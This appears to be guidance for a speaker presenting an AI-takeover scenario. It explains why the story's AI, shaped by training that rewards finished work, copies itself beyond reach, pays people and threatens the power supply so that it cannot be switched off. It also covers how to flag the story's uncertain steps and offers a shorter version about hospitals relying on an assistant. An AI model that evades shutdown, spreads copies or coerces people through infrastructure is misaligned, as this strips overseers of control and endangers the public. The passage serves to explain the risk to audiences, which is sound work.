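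The story gives two reasons why people don't switch the AI off. At first they could but find it too costly, and later the AI has copies that they can't reach. The AI's motive comes from training that rewards finished work, so the story doesn't require it to feel hatred or be conscious. It acts in the physical world by paying people and threatening the power supply. The story leaves out robots, which would probably remind listeners of a film, and doesn't name a year, which could turn out to be wrong.

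All three assumptions come after the halfway point, so the most frightening part of the account is also the least certain, and a speaker should tell the audience this. The last step is the easiest to challenge, since engineers might disconnect the power stations from the network and run them by hand. If a listener suggests that, the speaker can ask whether the local power company has ever tried it.

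Someone with only a minute to explain the scenario could stop after the third step and ask how the hospitals would buy insulin if the assistant failed. That version assumes nothing about what an AI system wants, and a hospital manager could start looking for the answer the same day.
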